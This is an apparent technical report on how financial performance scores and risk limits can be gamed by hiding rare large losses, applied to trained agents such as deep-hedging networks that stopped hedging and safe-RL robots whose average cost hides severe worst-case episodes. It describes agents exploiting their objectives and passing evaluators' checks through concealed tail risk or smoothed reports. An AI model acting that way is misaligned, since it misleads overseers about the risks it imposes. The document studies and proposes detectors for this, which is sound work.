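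### A high ratio after losing everything

In all these examples a crash would at least damage the Sharpe ratio, but Vovk (2018), in *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio*, shows that the ratio can stay high even when the record includes a total loss. In his example, a portfolio gains 5% in every period except the last, when it loses everything. As the number of periods grows, the average return approaches 5% and the standard deviation approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit. With 1,000 periods, it is about 1.5, including the final loss.

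This is possible because the Sharpe ratio adds returns, whereas an investor's wealth compounds. A 100% loss cancels only twenty 5% gains when returns are added, but it wipes out any number of them when returns are compounded.

Vovk finds the example somewhat unrealistic and calculates how high the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that loses money overall can be when losses are limited. If the portfolio can lose no more than 50% in any period, its ratio is at most 0.42. With a limit of 10%, the maximum is 0.16. Vovk compares these figures with the conventional threshold of 1 for a good Sharpe ratio and concludes that the ratio passes a sanity check.

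That comparison is too generous if the periods are short, because investors usually apply the threshold to yearly ratios. A daily ratio of 0.16 is about 2.5 a year, and a losing portfolio would need implausible daily gains of about 1,000% to reach it. If daily gains are also capped at 10%, a losing portfolio can still have a daily ratio of 0.05, or about 0.8 a year.

### Building the manipulation-proof measure

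The four researchers behind the formula for the best payoff also designed a score to resist it. Their article, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007), found that gaming has a substantial effect on the older measures even when trading is expensive. It then asked what a score would need in order to be immune, and arrived at four conditions, which Rácz summarizes:

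1. The score is a single number, so that it can rank any two funds.
2. It depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
3. A trader without information can't expect to raise it by departing from the benchmark, but a trader with information can.
4. It is consistent with the standard theory of how markets reach equilibrium.

These conditions determine the shape of the formula. The score has to increase with every return, or it would not reward a riskless profit. It also has to be concave, meaning each extra percentage point of return adds less than the one before. Otherwise, a manager could raise the expected score by borrowing more or adding gambles that pay nothing on average.

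The score also has to treat each period separately. If one period's contribution depended on the results of other periods, as it does in the Sharpe ratio, a manager could raise the score by adjusting risk in response to past results. A score that meets this requirement is an average of some function u of each period's return, or a simple transformation of that average.

The last step is to choose u. Economists call the average of u expected utility and describe an investor's dislike of risk by the curvature of u. For the benchmark to be the best choice for someone without information, u has to match the preferences of an investor who would willingly hold the benchmark. The standard model gives a power function, (1 + r)^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), which implies the same attitude to a given percentage risk at every level of wealth.

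The manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM) averages this function over the record and converts the result back into a rate of return:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_f,t))^(1−ρ) ]

Here the sum runs over all T periods, Δt is the length of a period in years, r_t is the fund's return in period t, r_f,t is the risk-free rate for that period, and ρ is the degree of risk aversion. A fund with a score of 3% is worth as much to the investor as a riskless asset that pays a continuously compounded 3% a year more than the risk-free rate.

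The benchmark determines the appropriate value of ρ. If r_b is the benchmark's return, then

ρ = (ln E[1 + r_b] − ln(1 + r_f)) / Var(ln(1 + r_b)).

The numerator is the benchmark's reward for risk, and the denominator is the risk. For the stock index in the earlier example, ρ is 0.10/0.15², or about 4.4. If the volatility were 20%, ρ would be 2.5. Most researchers use values from 2 to 4. The fund-rating company Morningstar ranks funds by a nearly identical score with ρ set to 3, according to *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017).

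The MPPM scores Vovk's portfolio correctly. If ρ is above 1, a return of −100% puts a zero in the denominator of one term, so the average is infinite and the score is minus infinity, no matter how many 5% gains the portfolio also records.

### Policies A and B under the MPPM

For the two budget agents, the risk-free rate is zero, and setting Δt to 1 gives a score per episode. With ρ = 3, the formula becomes −½ ln(average of 1/(1 + r)²).

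Policy A's two outcomes contribute 1/1.0055² = 0.9891 and 1/0.9955² = 1.0091. Their average is 0.99908, which gives a score of 0.046%. On a clean record, Policy B's outcomes contribute 1 and 1/1.002² = 0.9960, which gives a score of 0.100%. An evaluator who has only the clean record would prefer Policy B, as with the Sharpe ratio.

A crash leaves 10% of the budget, so it counts as 1/0.1² = 100 in the average. At the true rate of 2 crashes per 1,000 episodes, the average rises to 0.998 × 0.998 + 0.002 × 100 = 1.196, and the score falls to −8.9%.

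| Risk aversion | Policy A | Policy B, clean record | Policy B, true frequency of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 0.048% | 0.100% | −1.7% |
| ρ = 3 | 0.046% | 0.100% | −8.9% |
| ρ = 4 | 0.045% | 0.100% | −37% |

The choice of ρ hardly affects the first two columns but changes the last by a factor of more than 20. An evaluator who has seen only clean records cannot tell how much this choice matters.

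The protection against gaming applies to expected scores. Over many separate records of 250 episodes, Policy B's average score would be about −7.8%, far below Policy A's. But that average combines the 61% of records that score +0.10% with others that score −17% or worse, and an evaluator usually has only one record. (The average is −7.8% instead of −8.9% because, strictly speaking, the protection covers the average inside the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of a short record softens the penalty a little.)

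Approving a policy like B also takes more evidence under the MPPM. With ρ = 3, one 90% loss outweighs the gains from about 50,000 ordinary episodes, so Policy B would beat leaving the money idle only if it crashed less than once in 50,000 episodes. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 150,000 episodes without a crash, compared with only 2,700 to show that the gamble breaks even on average.

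An evaluator could add the missing loss to the record by hand. If the evaluator assumes that 90% losses occur in 1.2% of episodes, the upper bound after 250 clean episodes, the scores of Policy A and Policy B both drop to −39%, because their records are equally short and clean. This correction justifies caution about both policies, but distinguishing them requires information about how much each could lose.

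### How heavily the score penalizes tail risk

Even when the record includes the losses, the MPPM's penalty for a long left tail can be small. To measure this penalty, Maillard generated return distributions with chosen amounts of skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and calculated the MPPM for each. With normally distributed returns, the MPPM equals the average excess return minus a risk penalty of ρσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation. Maillard then calculated how much the tails add to that penalty.

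In the base case, ρ is 3 and σ is 6% per period, typical of monthly returns on a diversified share portfolio. The cost of risk is then 0.54% a month. Each unit of negative skewness increases this cost by about 3%, and each unit of excess kurtosis by less than 0.1%. A skewness of −2, a pronounced left tail, would therefore lower a fund's score by only about 0.03 percentage points a month. This penalty grows with volatility and ρ.

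Canepa, González and Skinner (2019), in *Hedge Fund Strategies*, cite a related criticism by Billio and colleagues, who found that at low values of ρ the MPPM mostly follows the average return and does not fully reflect skewness and kurtosis. Canepa and colleagues therefore calculated the MPPM for a wide range of ρ values.

This seems to conflict with Policy B's score of −8.9%, but the difference comes from the size of the loss. Consider three versions of Policy B that differ only in their crashes. In each version, the crash is just frequent enough to bring the average return to zero:

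| Loss in a crash | Frequency | Expected MPPM, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 101 episodes | −0.02% |
| 50% | 1 in 501 episodes | −0.20% |
| 90% | 1 in 901 episodes | −5.1% |

Leaving the money idle scores zero. The MPPM correctly scores all three gambles below zero, but the difference is large only when a crash nearly exhausts the budget. An agent that hides moderate losses therefore receives only a small penalty, even after the evaluator has seen the losses, and a slightly higher average return would offset that penalty.

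### The doubt ratio

A clean record can look suspicious even though it contains no loss. The doubt ratio measures this by comparing MPPM scores at two levels of risk aversion:

doubt ratio = Θ(2) / (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

For ordinary returns, the score falls in a nearly straight line as ρ increases. The doubt ratio is the value of ρ at which that line, if extended, reaches zero. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to see no advantage in the fund over a risk-free asset. Economists' estimates of people's risk aversion mostly lie between 1 and 5. A fund's returns are suspiciously steady if only an investor with a risk aversion of several hundred would turn it down.

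Rácz reports that the ratio's inventors applied it to 1,710 hedge funds and found 34, or 2%, with values significantly above 150. Other statistical tests for manipulated returns flagged about 80% of those 34. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove manipulation, since several tests may flag the same unusual smoothness in an honest fund.

Policy A's doubt ratio is about 40, and Policy B's is about 2,000 on a record with no crashes. The doubt ratio therefore flags Policy B before any crash, which neither the Sharpe ratio nor the MPPM can do.

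The doubt ratio flags Policy B only because its gains are so regular. If Policy B's ordinary returns had the same average of 0.1% but a standard deviation of 0.37%, its doubt ratio would fall below 150, even though its clean-record Sharpe ratio would still be about 0.27, nearly three times Policy A's. The test can also flag a harmless policy. If Policy A staked a quarter as much in each episode, its doubt ratio would rise to about 160, because shrinking every bet reduces the variance faster than the average. A high doubt ratio is therefore a reason to investigate an agent, but a low one is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

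The doubt ratio is also useful because the MPPM doesn't protect against return smoothing, which means spreading one period's gain or loss over several reports. The "manipulation-proof" in its name refers to trading and assumes honest reports. The formula implies that smoothing can improve the score, although Rácz writes that it can't. If Policy B crashes once in 250 episodes, its score is −17%. Spreading the loss evenly over all 250 reports, while keeping the final budget the same, raises the score to −0.8%.

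Evidence from hedge funds suggests that the choice of score matters when investors pick winners. In *Persistent Doubt*, González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016) sorted hedge funds by several measures. The top fifth by Sharpe ratio kept beating the middle fifth throughout the sample, but those funds also had persistently doubtful performance. When the researchers sorted by a version of the MPPM, the top funds' advantage was smaller and less lasting. However, a 2007 comparison by Eling and Schuhmacher, cited by Canepa and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratio ranked hedge funds almost identically to twelve alternative measures. If few records contain a crash, changing the formula will not change the ranking much.

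Rácz compared the exact MPPM with an approximation that uses only the mean and variance of returns. At ρ = 3, the two gave 30 of 32 Hungarian funds the same rank. But the approximation fails badly for policies that hide tail risk. With crashes at their true frequency, it gives Policy B a score of −1.4% instead of −8.9%. Rácz recommends the exact formula, which is no harder to calculate.

### Scoring trained agents

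As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored reinforcement-learning or language-model agents with the MPPM. Researchers who test agents on financial tasks still rely on the Sharpe ratio. For example, *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (2025) used it to compare an ordinary RL trader with one guided by a language model. The guided trader had the higher ratio on four of six stocks.

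*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) trains an agent directly on the Sharpe ratio of a whole run, which earlier work had approximated by assigning a reward to each step. This removes the mismatch between the training objective and the final score, but it also gives the agent the same incentives as the manager Goetzmann and colleagues describe. An agent that optimizes the ratio well enough should learn to sell off its best outcomes and to raise its stakes after a bad start, if the task allows either. This prediction follows from the mathematics, and no experiment has yet tested it.

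The Sharpe ratio can also mislead in the opposite direction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models bet on real-world events. Most bets earn little or nothing and a few pay very well, so the ratio penalizes a model for its rare large wins. All 23 models had negative ratios, the best being −0.013. When the average excess return is negative, a larger standard deviation moves the ratio closer to zero, so a model can rise in the ranking by making bets with more variable returns. The MPPM would avoid this problem because for a given average it always scores more variable returns lower.

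To use the MPPM on agents, an evaluator first has to express results as proportions of a budget. This is easy for a trading agent but hard when an agent's total reward is a count of points with an arbitrary zero. The choice of budget also affects the score. If the evaluator measures Policy B's results against ten times the original budget, a crash loses 9% of the budget instead of 90%. The expected score is then −0.011% and the average return is −0.008%, so the extra penalty for tail risk nearly disappears.

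Second, the score works only if no episode loses the whole budget. A single total loss produces a score of minus infinity, so the score cannot rank two agents that have each had one. The formula is undefined for larger losses. The evaluator can set the budget high enough to cover the worst case, as CAT also requires, but this weakens the penalty for all smaller losses.

Evaluators should also score each episode separately. Averaging results over batches before applying the formula has the same effect as return smoothing, even when nobody intends to mislead. If Policy B crashes once in a batch of ten, the batch's average return is about −9%, and the MPPM penalizes the crash only as a mild loss.

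The hardest requirement to meet is again the benchmark. The MPPM needs one that no unskilled agent could improve on. The market portfolio is supposed to fill that role for investors, but most tasks for agents have no equivalent. If the benchmark is to leave the money idle, the formula for ρ gives zero divided by zero, because idle money has neither excess return nor variance. The evaluator then has to decide directly how much loss is acceptable for a given gain, and should do so before seeing any agent's results.

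## Theory: risk limits that leave the far tail open

A developer can also control risk with a limit instead of a score. The agent then tries to earn as much as it can while keeping some measure of its risk below a set level. Banks manage their traders this way. An agent that optimizes hard enough might satisfy such a limit by making its losses rarer and larger. Finance researchers have worked out when this is possible.

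The choice of risk measure matters a lot for Policy B. Its VaR at the worst 1% is zero, because it crashes in only 0.2% of episodes. It could crash nearly five times as often, and lose its whole budget each time, and its VaR would still be zero. Its CVaR at the worst 1% is 18%, because a fifth of the worst 1% of episodes lose 90% and the rest lose nothing. A CVaR limit of 5% would rule out Policy B, if the evaluator knew its true crash rate.

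A CVaR limit can also fail to restrict large losses, as Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) show in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* with a simple kind of gamble. For example, a gamble might lose $100 with a probability of 0.2% and otherwise gain $25. The worst 1% of outcomes then contains one part loss to four parts gain, so its average, and therefore the CVaR, is zero. Because CVaR grows in proportion to the size of a position, it stays at zero even if the stakes are multiplied by a million, and the gamble never exceeds the limit.

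However, Herdegen and colleagues also show that CVaR never fails in this way for a gamble that breaks even or loses money on average. Policy B loses money on average, so its CVaR is positive and rises with the stakes. The gambles that can pass a CVaR limit however large the stakes are profitable on average, but may cause a loss too large for their owner to bear.

### How a VaR limit can enlarge the worst losses

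In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied an ordinary risk-averse investor under a VaR limit. The limit requires the investor's wealth at the end of the period to be above some floor, except with a small permitted probability.

The investor's best strategy is to buy no protection for good markets and just enough for moderately bad ones to finish exactly at the floor. The investor leaves the very worst markets, up to exactly the permitted probability, unprotected because protection costs most there. Paying for protection in moderately bad markets leaves the investor with less wealth in all other markets, including the worst ones.

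In one example, a risk limit allows an investor at most a 1% chance of ending the year with less than 90% of starting wealth. The stock market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and the interest rate is 5%. Without the limit, an investor with logarithmic utility would fall below this floor about 28% of the time. The limit cuts this to 1%, but leaves the investor with 11% less wealth in both the good markets and the worst ones. At the edge of the worst 1% of outcomes, the investor has 40% of starting wealth instead of 45%.

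This effect is fairly small. In the cases Basak and Shapiro tabulated, the VaR limit made losses in the worst markets 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. They also proposed a better limit, which caps the expected size of losses below the floor, valued at market prices. In many realistic cases, losses under the VaR limit were two to ten times as large as under this alternative.

The VaR limit can also encourage gambling partway through the period. If the market has fallen close to the unprotected region, the investor holds more shares than an investor without a limit would, hoping a recovery will lift wealth back to the floor. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) describes a more extreme version, in which the share of wealth in the risky asset grows without bound as conditions worsen.

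These results assume that a best strategy exists. *Preference-fitting Framework* (2026) points out that nobody has rigorously characterized the best portfolio under a VaR limit in the general case, because the set of permitted portfolios is not convex (a mixture of two permitted portfolios may break the limit). Basak and Shapiro computed explicit solutions for particular cases.

### A trader whom neither limit restrains

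In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) considered traders who, unlike Basak and Shapiro's investor, hardly care how much worse a large loss gets.

Such traders have an S-shaped utility function, an idea from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. Utility always rises with wealth and is concave for gains, as in the MPPM. For large losses, the pain grows more slowly than the loss. Formally, for some constants c > 0 and η between 0 and 1, any large enough loss K has a utility above −c × K^η. If η is one half, a loss 100 times as large hurts about 10 times as much.

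Such preferences may have psychological causes, but they can also be rational. A trader who would be fired whether the loss was $10 million or $10 billion has limited liability, meaning that someone else bears any losses beyond a certain point.

The theorem also needs two assumptions about the market. First, the market must be complete, meaning that the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price. Second, the price of covering a disaster, per dollar of expected payoff, must keep rising as disasters become rarer. This ratio is q_i/p_i for outcome i in Goetzmann and colleagues' notation, ignoring interest, and Armstrong and Brigo assume that it has no upper limit.

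Now suppose the CVaR at the worst fraction w of outcomes must not exceed C. The trader chooses a payoff with only two values: a gain of G, or a loss of K in a disaster with probability f, where f is smaller than w. The trader uses the whole limit by setting

[f × K − (w − f) × G] / w = C, or f × K = w × C + (w − f) × G.

As f shrinks, the expected loss f × K settles near w × (C + G), so the disaster itself grows roughly in proportion to 1/f.

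The trader pays for the gain G by selling the disaster cover. If the market pays R dollars per dollar of expected loss, the sale raises R × f × K. Since R can grow without limit as f shrinks, the sale can pay for any G the trader wants if f is small enough.

Finally, the disaster barely affects the trader's expected utility. Its contribution is at worst −f × c × K^η. Because K grows like 1/f, this shrinks like f^(1−η) and approaches zero as f does. The trader's expected utility therefore approaches the utility of receiving G for certain, and G can be as large as the trader likes. No strategy could do better even without the CVaR limit, so the limit doesn't lower the expected utility the trader can attain. A VaR limit at the same level is weaker, so it fails too.

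Suppose the trader wants to gain $10 million under a CVaR limit of $5 million over the worst 1% of outcomes. The last two columns compare a trader whose pain is the square root of the loss with a risk manager whose pain is its square, with the loss measured in millions of dollars.

| Probability of disaster | Loss in disaster | CVaR, worst 1% | Trader's expected pain | Manager's expected pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
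| 0.1% | $140 million | $5 million | 0.012 | 20 |
| 0.01% | $1.49 billion | $5 million | 0.004 | 222 |
| 0.001% | $14.99 billion | $5 million | 0.001 | 2,247 |

To finance this payoff, the trader needs to sell cover against a disaster for at least 67 times the expected loss. The standard Black–Scholes model of share prices allows this, but only for extremely unlikely disasters. For the stock index in Goetzmann and colleagues' example, cover against a disaster over one year sells at that multiple only if the disaster's probability is below about 1 in 20 billion. The loss would then be around $3 quadrillion, which the seller could never pay, so no sensible buyer would purchase the cover.

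Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that complete markets are an idealization, and they expect the infinitely bad outcomes in their theory to be merely very bad in practice. How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether real markets pay such high multiples for less extreme disasters.

### Other risk measures and real option prices

A later paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020), drops the assumption of a complete market and extends the result to other measures. Two of the conditions that a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, satisfies matter here. Doubling a position doubles its measured risk, and combining two positions never produces more measured risk than the sum of their separate risks.

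Suppose the trader finds a portfolio that costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and might make a gain. Armstrong and Brigo call this a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. The trader can add any multiple of it to an existing portfolio without raising the cost or the measured risk. A trader with limited liability who otherwise cares only about the average gain can then reach any expected utility. If the market offers no ρ-arbitrage, the limit restrains even this trader.

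In a complete market, a CVaR limit on the worst fraction w of outcomes fails if and only if the market pays at least 1/w dollars per dollar of expected loss in some outcomes that could occur. For a limit on the worst 1%, the threshold is $100 per dollar of expected loss.

Armstrong and Brigo looked for such opportunities in the quoted prices of S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014, allowing for the gap between buying and selling prices. They estimated the probabilities with two models. The first, a GARCH model in which volatile days tend to follow one another, was fitted to past returns. The second, a mixture of two distributions, was fitted to the option prices.

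Under both models, a CVaR limit at the worst 1% would have failed on all five days. Under the mixture model, even a limit at the worst 0.01% would have failed. Under the GARCH model, the lowest level at which a limit failed ranged from under 0.01% to 0.39%. On one day, two runs of the same GARCH calculation gave different levels, one under 0.01% and the other 0.19%.

These results show that the problem can arise at real prices, but they depend on the estimated probabilities. If a model understates the chance of a crash, selling crash insurance will look more profitable than it is. The calculation also assumes the trader can buy or sell unlimited quantities at the quoted prices, which no real market allows.

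The problem mostly disappears without options. If all assets have normally distributed returns, a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of outcomes fails only if some portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.67 over the period. Armstrong and Brigo consider such a ratio unrealistic for periods of a year or less.

### Limits that do restrain the trader

In the last column of the table, the manager's pain grows faster than the loss, so making the disaster rarer and larger increases the expected pain. Armstrong and Brigo therefore propose limiting the expected value of K^γ, where K is the size of the loss and γ is greater than 1. This is a limit on expected concave utility, which also underlies the MPPM.

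In a complete market, the limit works if no finite budget lets the trader reach maximum utility and the market does not pay too much for taking on the risk of rare disasters. The second condition is, precisely, that the average of (q_i/p_i)^(γ/(γ−1)) is finite. If γ is 2, this is equivalent to the highest attainable Sharpe ratio being finite. A gentler penalty makes the condition stricter. For example, if γ is 1.1, the eleventh power of q_i/p_i must have a finite average.

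The Black–Scholes model meets the market condition for every γ above 1. If the trader's utility has no upper bound, any series of strategies that raises it toward infinity also drives the manager's utility toward minus infinity. Armstrong and Brigo's 2020 paper adds a simpler result for markets with finitely many assets and fixed prices, where such a limit fails only if there is a riskless profit at no cost.

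Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected losses should also restrain this trader, although they did not study S-shaped utility. The limit applies to losses valued at market prices, so with a floor of zero and a limit of $5 million, the trader can raise at most $5 million by selling disaster cover. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) offers another option, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which stays close to CVaR but is sensitive to scaling up a position that could lose money.

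A manager can also keep a VaR or CVaR limit and check it continually. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies this approach for a trader who can hold only one risky asset and cash. The manager calculates the risk of the current holding over a short window, such as a day, and requires it to always stay below the limit.

If returns are normal, this usually amounts to a cap on the size of the holding. Such a cap restrains the trader because producing the two-valued payoff from shares alone can require an enormous holding near the end of the period. The limit does not cap the holding if the asset's average gain is so high that a larger holding has a lower measured risk. With a CVaR limit at the worst 1% and an interest rate of zero, the limit caps the holding if the asset's yearly Sharpe ratio is below 2.67 for a one-year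 window, or below about 42 for a one-day window.

The dollar amount of the limit doesn't determine whether the method works at all, but it still matters to the manager. In a simulated example with a 30-day window, Armstrong and colleagues found that the manager would have preferred no trading once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital.

This protection fails if the trader can buy and sell derivatives. A contract can meet the limit today despite a huge possible loss. If the market later moves toward that loss, the trader can replace the contract with another that meets the limit. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can keep doing this until the end of the period. They suggest using stress tests or limits on expected utility instead.

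### Whether the results apply to trained agents

None of these papers tests a trained agent, so they apply to one only by analogy. The closest parallel is a capped penalty. Under the 10% cap from the budget task, a learner is penalized no more for a 90% loss than for a 10% loss, just as a trader with limited liability is no worse off when a large loss grows.

A CVaR limit will not help much if the developer calculates CVaR from the capped scores. Policy B's CVaR at the worst 1% would then be only 2%, so the policy would pass a limit of 5%. Developers already train some hedging agents on CVaR, so it matters which losses they use to calculate it.

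If the developer uses the true losses, the theorem applies only when the gain per unit of expected loss keeps rising as the disasters risked become rarer. Policy B gains about 0.1% per ordinary episode in exchange for an expected loss of 0.18%, a ratio of 0.56. A CVaR limit at the worst 1% stops being effective only when that ratio reaches about 100.

If the available gambles all pay about as badly as Policy B, a CVaR limit of 5% on the worst 1% of episodes keeps the expected loss from crashes to about 0.05% per episode. The agent can still meet this limit by making crashes rarer and larger, so the limit does not cap the size of a single crash.

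A trading agent with access to options comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, though a broker's margin rules would limit its positions. An agent that sells warranties might also meet them. If it charges at least $1 per warranty, and a product has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that costs $10,000, the customer pays at least 100 times the expected loss. Losses would average out over many warranties if failures were independent, but not if every unit had the same fault.

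Driving probably does not meet the conditions. A car can save only a limited amount of time by taking risks, and it gains nothing more by making its crashes rarer and worse. A coding agent that skips a backup is a mixed case. The time saved may be worth more than 100 times the expected loss, and the limit would then allow the shortcut. But the agent can't save more time than the backup would have taken.

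Errors in a simulator may matter more than any of these cases. If the simulator produces Policy B's crash once in 100,000 episodes instead of once in 500, the measured CVaR at the worst 1% falls from 18% to 0.09%. An agent that searches for the highest reward under the limit will tend to find gambles whose risk the simulator understates. These gambles can lose money on average in reality, but CVaR is no longer reliable with losing gambles when the simulator gets their odds wrong. A limit on concave utility has the same problem.

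Caps on individual actions, such as a car's speed or the amount an agent can spend at once, are a natural equivalent of continual limits. They should work well when the possible loss is proportional to the size of the action, as with a holding of shares. They are much weaker if the agent can sign contracts, because guaranteeing someone else's debt may cost nothing at signing but create a very large liability. The developer could close that gap by counting the largest possible payout against the spending cap when the agent signs.

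## Experiments: trained agents that take on tail risk

It is hard to judge whether a trained agent takes too much risk without knowing what a safer agent would have done. Option hedging suits these experiments because it has an accepted safe policy, which researchers can run in the same simulated markets as the trained agent.

### Hedging agents that stopped hedging

Suppose a bank sells a call option that lets its holder buy a share for $100 in three months. If the share is then worth $120, the bank owes $20. To offset this, the bank buys shares and adjusts its holding every day. Under the standard rule, called the delta hedge, the bank holds 0.55 shares if a $1 rise in the share price would add 55 cents to the option's value.

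In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to choose the holding instead. They simulated share prices with a GARCH model in which falls raise later volatility more than gains do. The model was fitted to S&P 500 returns from 2016 to 2020. They trained each network on 400,000 price paths of 63 trading days and tested it on another 100,000. The option sold for $3.16.

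The networks differed only in their training objective. Each minimized the CVaR of its losses, which is the average loss over the worst paths, but the share of paths included varied. At 5%, the objective counts only bad outcomes, while at 99% it includes nearly all the profitable paths too, so minimizing it is close to maximizing the average profit.

| Paths counted in training | Average profit beyond the delta hedge | Rank correlation with the delta hedge's holdings |
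|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −$0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 10% | −$0.23 | 0.96 |
| Worst 5% | −$0.37 | 0.97 |

The networks trained on the worst half of paths or more stopped hedging. They earned $1.37 more than the delta hedge on average, or 43% of the option's price, but their profits had a fat left tail. Networks trained on the worst 15% or less stayed close to the delta hedge and improved on it slightly. The one trained on the worst 5% cut the average loss on those paths from $3.22 to $3.10.

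The extra $1.37 must have come from owning shares, because the option's payoff is the same under both policies. Simulated share prices rose by about 0.06% a day, so a profit of that size implies an average holding about a third of a share above the delta hedge. The delta hedge averages a little over half a share, so the total would be close to one share. A bank that has sold a call and holds one share is in the same position as a seller of puts, with a limited gain if the price rises and a loss if it falls. On this rough estimate, the networks took nearly the same position as a put seller, although they had no puts to sell.

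The network trained on the worst 99% of paths made an average profit of $1.92 over those paths, compared with $0.55 for the delta hedge. It did far better by the measure its developers had chosen, so nothing had malfunctioned. The large losses occurred in training too, but they counted for little. A risk manager would probably not choose the worst 99% as an objective, but might consider the worst 50% cautious enough, and it produced the same behavior. The experiments tested nothing between 50% and 15%, so we don't know where in that range hedging breaks down.

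### The difference from a baseline as a detector

An evaluator can turn this comparison into a test by running the agent and a safe baseline on the same episodes, subtracting the baseline's position from the agent's at every step, and studying the difference as if it were a separate policy. The subtraction removes whatever the task forces on both policies. In the hedging example, it removes the option's payoff and leaves only the agent's extra bet on shares.

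François and colleagues called the remainder a statistical arbitrage if it required no money at the start and had a measured risk below zero, which is close to Armstrong and Brigo's ρ-arbitrage. The networks trained on the worst 80% of paths or more met this criterion. The one trained on the worst 50% narrowly missed it, because its remainder lost an average of $0.07 over the worst half of paths. An evaluator using only this criterion would have passed that network, even though it made the same average profit as the others and its holdings were just as unrelated to the delta hedge.

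Comparing holdings may also work before any large loss occurs, because a network that holds nearly a whole share when the hedge is half a share probably does so on calm days too. The experiment doesn't show how many calm episodes an evaluator would need to notice this.

The method depends on a baseline that does the same job as the agent. For the two budget agents, the only baseline so far has been to leave the money idle, and Policy B's clean record looks just as good after subtracting it. A developer could use an earlier, trusted version of an agent as the baseline, but a more capable agent will often behave differently from it for good reasons.

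### Departures that were not speculation

The same four researchers later found a large departure of this harmless kind. In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) trained networks to hedge a call and a put sold together, using shares and another call option. They compared the networks with delta-gamma hedging, which also protects against changes in the delta itself. The networks started with much smaller option positions than this baseline and built them up gradually. When trading had a cost, the correlation between the networks' option positions and the baseline's stayed near zero for much of the three months.

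In the earlier experiment, a low correlation was a sign of speculation, but here the networks were just hedging better. With no trading costs, the average loss on the worst 5% of paths was $0.51 for the network trained on that measure, compared with $1.93 for the baseline. When the researchers subtracted the baseline, the remaining profits were either symmetric around zero or shifted toward losses. The networks' option positions also had almost no correlation with how well the market paid for taking risk.

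The two results are compatible because the later networks had little reason to speculate. Their training objectives used either squared errors or the worst 5% of paths. The researchers also penalized any path on which the shortfall exceeded the portfolio's starting value, to stop the networks from doubling their bets after losses.

One of the two risk measures that the later test applied to the remainder could not have detected speculation. It averages squared losses, and that average can't be negative, so no strategy could have counted as a statistical arbitrage under it. Policy B would also have passed under the other measure, CVaR at the worst 5%, since its true CVaR at that level is 3.6%. The shape of the profit distribution is better evidence that these networks were not speculating.

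Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, found a departure that works like buying insurance. A market maker trades options with clients and has to hedge the positions it accumulates. The researchers trained an agent to choose how much of the delta to hedge, aiming to improve the worst 5% of results. They used S&P 500 prices and option quotes from 1996 to 2017 for training and tested the agent on data from 2018 to August 2023.

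On average the agent hedged about 95% of the delta and left a small net bet on falling prices. Its average loss in the worst 5% of episodes was 3.1% smaller than the delta hedge's, but the effect depended on the direction of the market:

| Market during the episode | Change in average loss, worst 5% |
|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | 7.4% larger |
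| Volatile and rising | 9.9% larger |

The agent had moved some of its risk from falling markets to rising ones. This slightly lowered its average profit but left the standard deviation unchanged, so its Sharpe ratio was lower than the delta hedge's. An evaluator who ranked the two by that ratio would have preferred the delta hedge, even though the agent had milder crashes.

The overall gain is uncertain because the test covers a single stretch of history. When Chen and colleagues resampled that period in blocks of 63 trading days, the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero, although all five training runs had beaten the delta hedge. Agents trained in a simulator with constant volatility and no crashes left almost no net bet and did 1.0% worse than delta hedging. The protective behavior seems to depend on crashes in the training data.

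### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

Robot simulations have no equivalent of the delta hedge, but their designers can set a safety budget in advance. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. The robot earns reward for doing the task and incurs a cost on each step that breaks a safety rule. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget allows an average cost of 25 per episode.

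These algorithms restrict only the average. Several of them add a penalty for cost to the reward and raise it while the average exceeds the budget. Two policies with the same average cost get the same penalty, even if one of them concentrates its violations in a few terrible episodes. Tetteh and Fleming therefore ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and also calculated the average cost of the worst ten, which is the CVaR at the worst 10%. Five of their nine results are:

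| Algorithm and task | Training runs | Total reward | Average cost | Average cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
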